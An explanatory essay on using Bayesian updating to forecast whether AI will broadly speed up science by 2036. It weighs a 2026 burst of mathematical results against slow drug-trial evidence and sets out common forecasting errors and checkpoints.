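In December 2026, the evidence from mathematics suggested that AI was speeding up research enormously, while drug trials gave little sign of it. Both can be true if AI helps some kinds of research much more than others, or if medical results come later. To weigh these explanations, a forecaster can write down several hypotheses and estimate how likely each signal would be under each one.

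### Four hypotheses

The hypotheses below are about the average speedup over the ten years from a clock start in 2026:

- **Broad:** science speeds up about tenfold, including biology and medicine.
- **Split:** a large speedup happens only where computers can check results, as in mathematics and software.
- **Modest:** science speeds up by at most a factor of two.
- **None:** science has no lasting speedup.

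Some outcomes fall between these, so the forecaster also needs a rule for sorting them. One option is to set the boundary between a twofold and a tenfold speedup at their geometric mean, √(2 × 10) ≈ 4.5. A fivefold speedup in biology, the low end of Amodei's range, would then count as broad, but a threefold speedup would not.

Suppose, for illustration, that the forecaster's priors are 10% for broad, 20% for split, 40% for modest and 30% for none. The 10% for broad is near the top of the range that past research technologies support.

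### What the burst in mathematics changes

With several hypotheses, the forecaster multiplies each prior by the likelihood, the probability that the hypothesis gave to the signal, and divides by the total:

new probability = prior × likelihood ÷ sum of the four products

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of the 2026 burst | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 10% | 0.6 | 0.060 | 25% |
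| Split | 20% | 0.8 | 0.160 | 66% |
| Modest | 40% | 0.05 | 0.020 | 8% |
| None | 30% | 0.01 | 0.003 | 1% |

The likelihoods are judgments. Split has the highest likelihood because it predicts this pattern specifically, while a broad speedup could have begun later or in another field. The last two are above zero because the burst might be temporary. AI could have solved a backlog of problems that were almost within reach, and the pace would then fall back.

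The probability of broad rises from 10% to 25% only because modest and none become much less likely. Broad was half as likely as split before the burst and is only three-eighths as likely after it. More proofs will not help the forecaster choose between broad and split, because these hypotheses differ in their predictions about biology.

### Adding the medical signals

No AI-discovered drug had won FDA approval by November 2026. This doesn't count against the broad hypothesis, because trials are too slow for us to expect an approval by then even if the hypothesis is true. Of the 75 AI-discovered drugs in the 2024 analysis, 67 were still in trials in 2023, mostly in phases 1 and 2, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*.

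Suppose the chance of seeing no approval by now is 90% if broad is true and 95% otherwise. The small difference allows for the possibility that an early AI-designed drug worked so well that it finished its trials unusually quickly. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.95, so the probability of broad falls only from 25% to 24%.

Phase 2 results are slightly more informative. Roland reported that AI-enabled programmes passed phase 2 about as often as similar programmes without AI. A broad speedup requires better biological ideas, which should eventually raise the pass rate. But the drugs now finishing phase 2 came from the AI of several years ago, and *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* cautions that the earlier analysis of AI-discovered drugs used a small, non-random sample. A reasonable guess is that a pass rate no better than usual had a 60% chance under the broad-speedup hypothesis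 and an 80% chance otherwise, a likelihood ratio of 0.75.

The median duration of clinical development also rose, from 8.9 years in 2024 to 10 in 2025. This slowdown came before the clock start, so it is weak evidence of what AI will do afterward. Applied Clinical Trials reports that the same data also showed an improvement in the overall productivity of clinical development in 2025, mainly because late-stage trials went better. Assigning this evidence a likelihood of 45% under broad and 50% otherwise gives a likelihood ratio of 0.9.

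The table adds the signals one at a time. Some rows do not total 100% because of rounding.

| After adding | Broad | Split | Modest | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (priors) | 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| The burst in mathematics | 25% | 66% | 8% | 1% |
| No approved AI-discovered drug | 24% | 67% | 8% | 1% |
| Ordinary phase 2 results | 19% | 71% | 9% | 1% |
| Longer development times | 17% | 72% | 9% | 1% |

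Mathematics roughly tripled the odds of a broad speedup, and the three medical signals together cut them by about a third.

### A sceptic and an optimist

Other people would choose different inputs. The sceptic below starts with a 2% chance of a broad speedup and thinks a temporary burst in mathematics was fairly likely anyway. The sceptic also gives the medical signals more weight, with ratios of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. The optimist starts at 30% and dismisses nearly all the medical evidence as too early to matter.

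| | Sceptic | Main case | Optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priors (broad, split, modest, none) | 2%, 10%, 38%, 50% | 10%, 20%, 40%, 30% | 30%, 30%, 30%, 10% |
| Likelihoods of the burst, in the same order | 0.6, 0.8, 0.2, 0.05 | 0.6, 0.8, 0.05, 0.01 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.05, 0.01 |
| Combined ratio of the medical signals | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.9 |
| Result after mathematics | 6%, 41%, 39%, 13% | 25%, 66%, 8%, 1% | 48%, 48%, 3%, 0.2% |
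| Result after all signals | 2%, 43%, 41%, 13% | 17%, 72%, 9%, 1% | 46%, 51%, 3%, 0.2% |

All three now think it much less likely than before that science will see no lasting speedup. None of them puts the probability of a broad speedup above 50%, and the burst in mathematics didn't raise anyone's odds of a broad speedup relative to a split outcome.

Split has a strong lead over modest in the main case, but the sceptic finds the two almost equally likely, and would prefer modest after raising the likelihood of a temporary burst from 0.2 to 0.25. The probability of a broad speedup ranges from 2% to 46%, and most of that gap comes from the priors. The optimist's odds on broad were 21 times the sceptic's at the start and are 35 times the sceptic's at the end, so the evidence so far has moved them further apart. They need a signal whose strength they agree on before it arrives.

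### Errors that distort the result

Leaving out a hypothesis can do more damage than choosing slightly wrong numbers. Suppose the forecaster forgets about split and considers only broad, modest and none, with their priors in the same proportions. The burst in mathematics then raises the probability of broad to 72%:

0.060 ÷ (0.060 + 0.020 + 0.003) = 0.72

A forecaster who hasn't considered that AI might transform mathematics but not medicine will see that it has transformed mathematics and conclude that medicine, a harder field, will follow.

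Counting related signals separately is another common mistake. The news from mathematics came in three main instalments, in September, October and November. Someone who applied the likelihoods in the first table three times would cut the combined probability of modest and none from 9% to 0.04%. But the same generation of AI models lay behind much of this news, so later proofs were less surprising once the first had appeared. The correct rule for two signals is

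chance of both = chance of the first × chance of the second, given the first

If, under every hypothesis, models that could solve Navier–Stokes had a 70% chance of producing another famous proof within three months, the later proof would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and would give no reason to update further.

Agreement between forecasters can mislead for the same reason. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat the shift towards earlier dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a robust signal because surveys, prediction markets and models have all moved that way. They also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, and can therefore make the same errors. If the people behind all three methods were reacting to the same news, their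 agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

A forecaster can also mistake an expected lack of results for bad news. In the main case, someone who forgot how long trials take might think that a broad speedup had only a 30% chance of producing no approved drug by now, instead of 90%. Their probability of a broad speedup would fall from 25% to 9%, when it should fall only to 24%. A lack of results becomes more informative later. Suppose a broad speedup has a 5% chance of causing a surge in drug approvals by 2028, a 30% chance by 2031 and a 90% chance by 2036, and that no surge would occur under any other hypothesis. The likelihood ratio for seeing no surge is 0.95 in 2028, 0.7 in 2031 and 0.1 in 2036.

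Believers can protect the thesis from any disappointment by moving the clock start. They may have a good reason, since powerful AI could really arrive late, but the later date should have had its own share of the prior from the beginning. Suppose the forecaster divides the 10% for broad into 6% for a start in 2026 and 4% for a start in 2028. Then a result arrives that is only a tenth as likely under the 2026 start as under everything else. The new probability of broad is

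(0.6 + 4) ÷ (0.6 + 4 + 90) = 4.9%

A believer who simply moved the whole 10% to 2028 would treat the disappointment as if it had never happened.

### How people misjudge the strength of evidence

Even people who avoid these mistakes tend to misjudge how much a signal should change their minds. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, tested this with 500 people and two decks of cards, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds. A computer drew one card from a randomly chosen deck, and participants estimated the chance that it came from each deck. The card was stronger evidence when the decks differed more.

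Almost everyone changed their estimate in the right direction, but by the wrong amount. On average, people treated very weak signals as more than twice as strong as they were, and very strong ones as about two-thirds as strong. They switched from overreacting to underreacting at a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Augenblick and colleagues suggest this happens because people know which way a signal points but are unsure of its strength, so they shift their guess towards a typical strength. The bias was smaller in people with more practice at the task.

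This curve fits the results:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

Strength here is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. If the curve also holds for news about AI, which nobody has tested, forecasters would overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Suppose a forecaster starts at 20% and reads ten independent, mildly encouraging stories, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.05. The probability should rise to 29%, but the forecaster would raise it to 38%. If the same forecaster instead saw one strong result with a ratio of 20, the probability should rise to 83%, but the forecaster would raise it only to 65%.

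The pattern also appears outside card games. In another experiment, basketball fans overreacted to a basket early in an imaginary game, when it hardly affects who wins, and underreacted to one near the end. Augenblick and colleagues also studied about 20 years of prices for options on the S&P 500, an index of American shares. Prices moved too much in response to news when the options had months to run, but not in their last two weeks. Predictions about medicine in 2036 will take much longer to settle, so overreaction to daily news is probably the greater danger for now.

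The wording of a question matters too. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that people underreact when they infer a hidden state but overreact when they use the same information to forecast an outcome. Whether a broad speedup is under way is a hidden state, while the number of drugs approved in 2036 is an outcome. A forecaster can keep the two consistent by calculating one from the other. If the chance of at least 250 approvals in 2036 is 50% under broad and 1% otherwise, then with broad at 17% the overall chance is

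0.17 × 50% + 0.83 × 1% = 9%

### Revisions should not be predictable

A forecaster can check for overreaction and underreaction without knowing the right answer, because today's forecast should equal the average of the forecasts they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose a forecaster gives a broad speedup a 17% chance but thinks next year's evidence is equally likely to move that to 27% or 13%. The average is 20%, so the forecast should be 20% today.

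The record of AGI forecasts suggests that experts have updated too slowly. Sarma and colleagues note that the median date in one large survey moved 13 years earlier between two rounds a year apart, and that forecasts made with other methods have also moved earlier. If someone could have predicted that later revisions would go the same way, the experts were underreacting. But a run of surprises in one direction can also happen by chance, especially when all the experts are following the same technology.

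Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, developed a test that also catches people who change their minds too often. For a probability p, they define two quantities:

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

movement = the sum of the squared changes in p

If a forecaster reacts correctly to evidence, movement should on average equal the reduction in uncertainty. For example, the chance that two coins will both land heads starts at 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the first coin lands heads, the chance rises to 50%, and the second coin then moves it to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125. If the first coin lands tails, the chance drops to 0%, for a movement of 0.25² = 0.0625. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875. This equals the starting uncertainty, all of which is gone once the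 result is known.

Suppose a forecaster who starts at 10% swings between 10% and 40% every six months for ten years. Each swing adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the total movement, so 20 swings add up to 1.8. The initial uncertainty was 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, a twentieth of that. Someone who reacted correctly would have at most a 5% chance of moving so much.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. People who revised too much on one question tended to do so on others, so forecasters could use their past records to help correct the habit.

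### Fixing the rules beforehand

The best protection against these errors is to decide what a result will mean before seeing it. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) describes a way to do this for software that tries to spot growing areas of biomedical research. Each bet fixes a date, a set of candidate topics, a rule for judging them and a comparison with chance. The software then picks exactly 20 topics. A pick counts as a success if the annual number of papers on that topic triples within three years and reaches at least 100.

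Gracia seals each list by recording its digital fingerprint, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file, in the public Bitcoin blockchain. People can then check that the list existed on the date of the recording without seeing its contents. Five of the six lists come due in early 2029 and the last in early 2030.

The comparison with chance matters most. In a test on past data, the software filled 120 places and 85 of its choices succeeded. Random choices from all topics would have produced 1.8 successes, while random choices from the software's own candidates would have produced 26.7. The software therefore did about 47 times as well as chance by the first comparison and about three times as well by the second. The choice of comparison matters in the same way for AI-discovered drugs.

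Gracia also specified in advance how to interpret the results. If the new lists match the old success rate of about 14 in 20, the test on past data was fair. If they do worse but still beat the roughly 4.5 in 20 expected by chance, that test overstated the software's accuracy. If they do no better than chance, Gracia will publish that the earlier success was an artefact. This commitment is valuable because the earlier evidence is weak. Gracia, whose company owns the software, developed it on the same past data and has not published how it works. Even success would show only that people wrote many papers about a topic, which may have been a passing fashion.

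Sarma and colleagues give conflicting advice about fixed rules. In their summary, they recommend concrete triggers for reassessing plans, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own. In a later chapter, they warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically, because thresholds are hard to specify in advance and people dispute what they mean once AI crosses them. They instead list indicators, each with the disagreement it would help settle. For example, the share of AI research that AI does is evidence about how suddenly AI might improve.

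Forecasters can avoid most of this conflict because they need to decide in advance only how far a result will change their beliefs, not what anyone should do about it. They can write down when the clock starts, the measure, its baseline and the likelihood ratio, and record any later correction alongside the original. Publishing these is usually simpler than sealing them, unless people might aim for the target. For example, if investors began to treat the number of drugs entering phase 1 as the official test of AI, companies would have a reason to start trials of weak candidates.

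### Checkpoints to 2036

The table gives illustrative predictions for a clock that starts in 2026. They are based on the assumptions that 15% of drugs now reach phase 3 within four years of their first human trial, and that the FDA approves about 50 drugs a year.

| End of | Measure | Broad | Split | Modest | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Share of famous open problems in mathematics solved that year, compared with the rate before AI | Over 10 times | Over 10 times | Up to 2 times | About the same |
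| 2027 | FDA decision on zasocitinib, due in March | 92% chance of approval | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 2028 | Drugs entering phase 1 that year, compared with 2025 | 2 times or more | 1 to 2 times | 1 to 2 times | About the same |
| 2031 | Share of the drugs that entered trials in 2027 that reached phase 3 within four years | 30% or more | About 15% | 15 to 20% | About 15% |
| 2036 | FDA approvals that year | 250 or more | 50 to 100 | 50 to 100 | About 50 |
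| 2036 | American cancer death rate, with 2026 as 100 | Under 50 | 66 to 82 | 66 to 82 | About 82 |

The cancer figure for a broad speedup allows for a lag. If the death rate falls by 2% a year until 2033 and by 20% a year for the next three years, it ends at 44. That is far above Amodei's target of 5 but would still be strong evidence of such a speedup. The final statistics would not appear until 2037 or 2038.

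The 2027 checkpoints can't distinguish broad from split. Approval of zasocitinib would make headlines, since some analysts think the drug could eventually earn $5 billion a year, according to pharmaphorum, but the approval should hardly change the forecast. The results in the table below matter more. The chances are judgments, and the "not broad" column mostly reflects split, which accounts for 87% of the probability not assigned to broad in the main case.

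| Result | Chance if broad | Chance if not broad | Odds of broad multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least twice as many drugs enter phase 1 in 2028 as in 2025 | 70% | 35% | 2 |
| Fewer than twice as many do | 30% | 65% | 0.46 |
| At least 30% of the drugs from 2027 reach phase 3 by the end of 2031 | 60% | 10% | 6 |
| Fewer than 30% do | 40% | 90% | 0.44 |
| A drug with a very large effect on a common cancer is in phase 3 by the end of 2031 | 80% | 40% | 2 |
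| No such drug is in phase 3 | 20% | 60% | 0.33 |

Rising phase 1 entries only double the odds, because AI might produce many poor drug candidates whichever hypothesis is true. Faster progress through trials is harder to explain without better drugs or better trials, so it raises the odds more.

These ratios also pass the test for predictable revisions. A good result at the 2028 checkpoint would raise the probability of the broad outcome from 17% to about 30%, and a bad result would lower it to about 9%. The good result has a 41% chance and the bad one a 59% chance, so the average is still 17%.

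The two checkpoints for 2031 overlap because one outstanding cancer drug could help satisfy both, so a forecaster should multiply by only one of their ratios, or estimate the chance of the second result given the first. A forecaster now at 17% who updates on the 2028 result and the share of drugs reaching phase 3 would be at 72% by the end of 2031 if both results were good and at 4% if both were bad.
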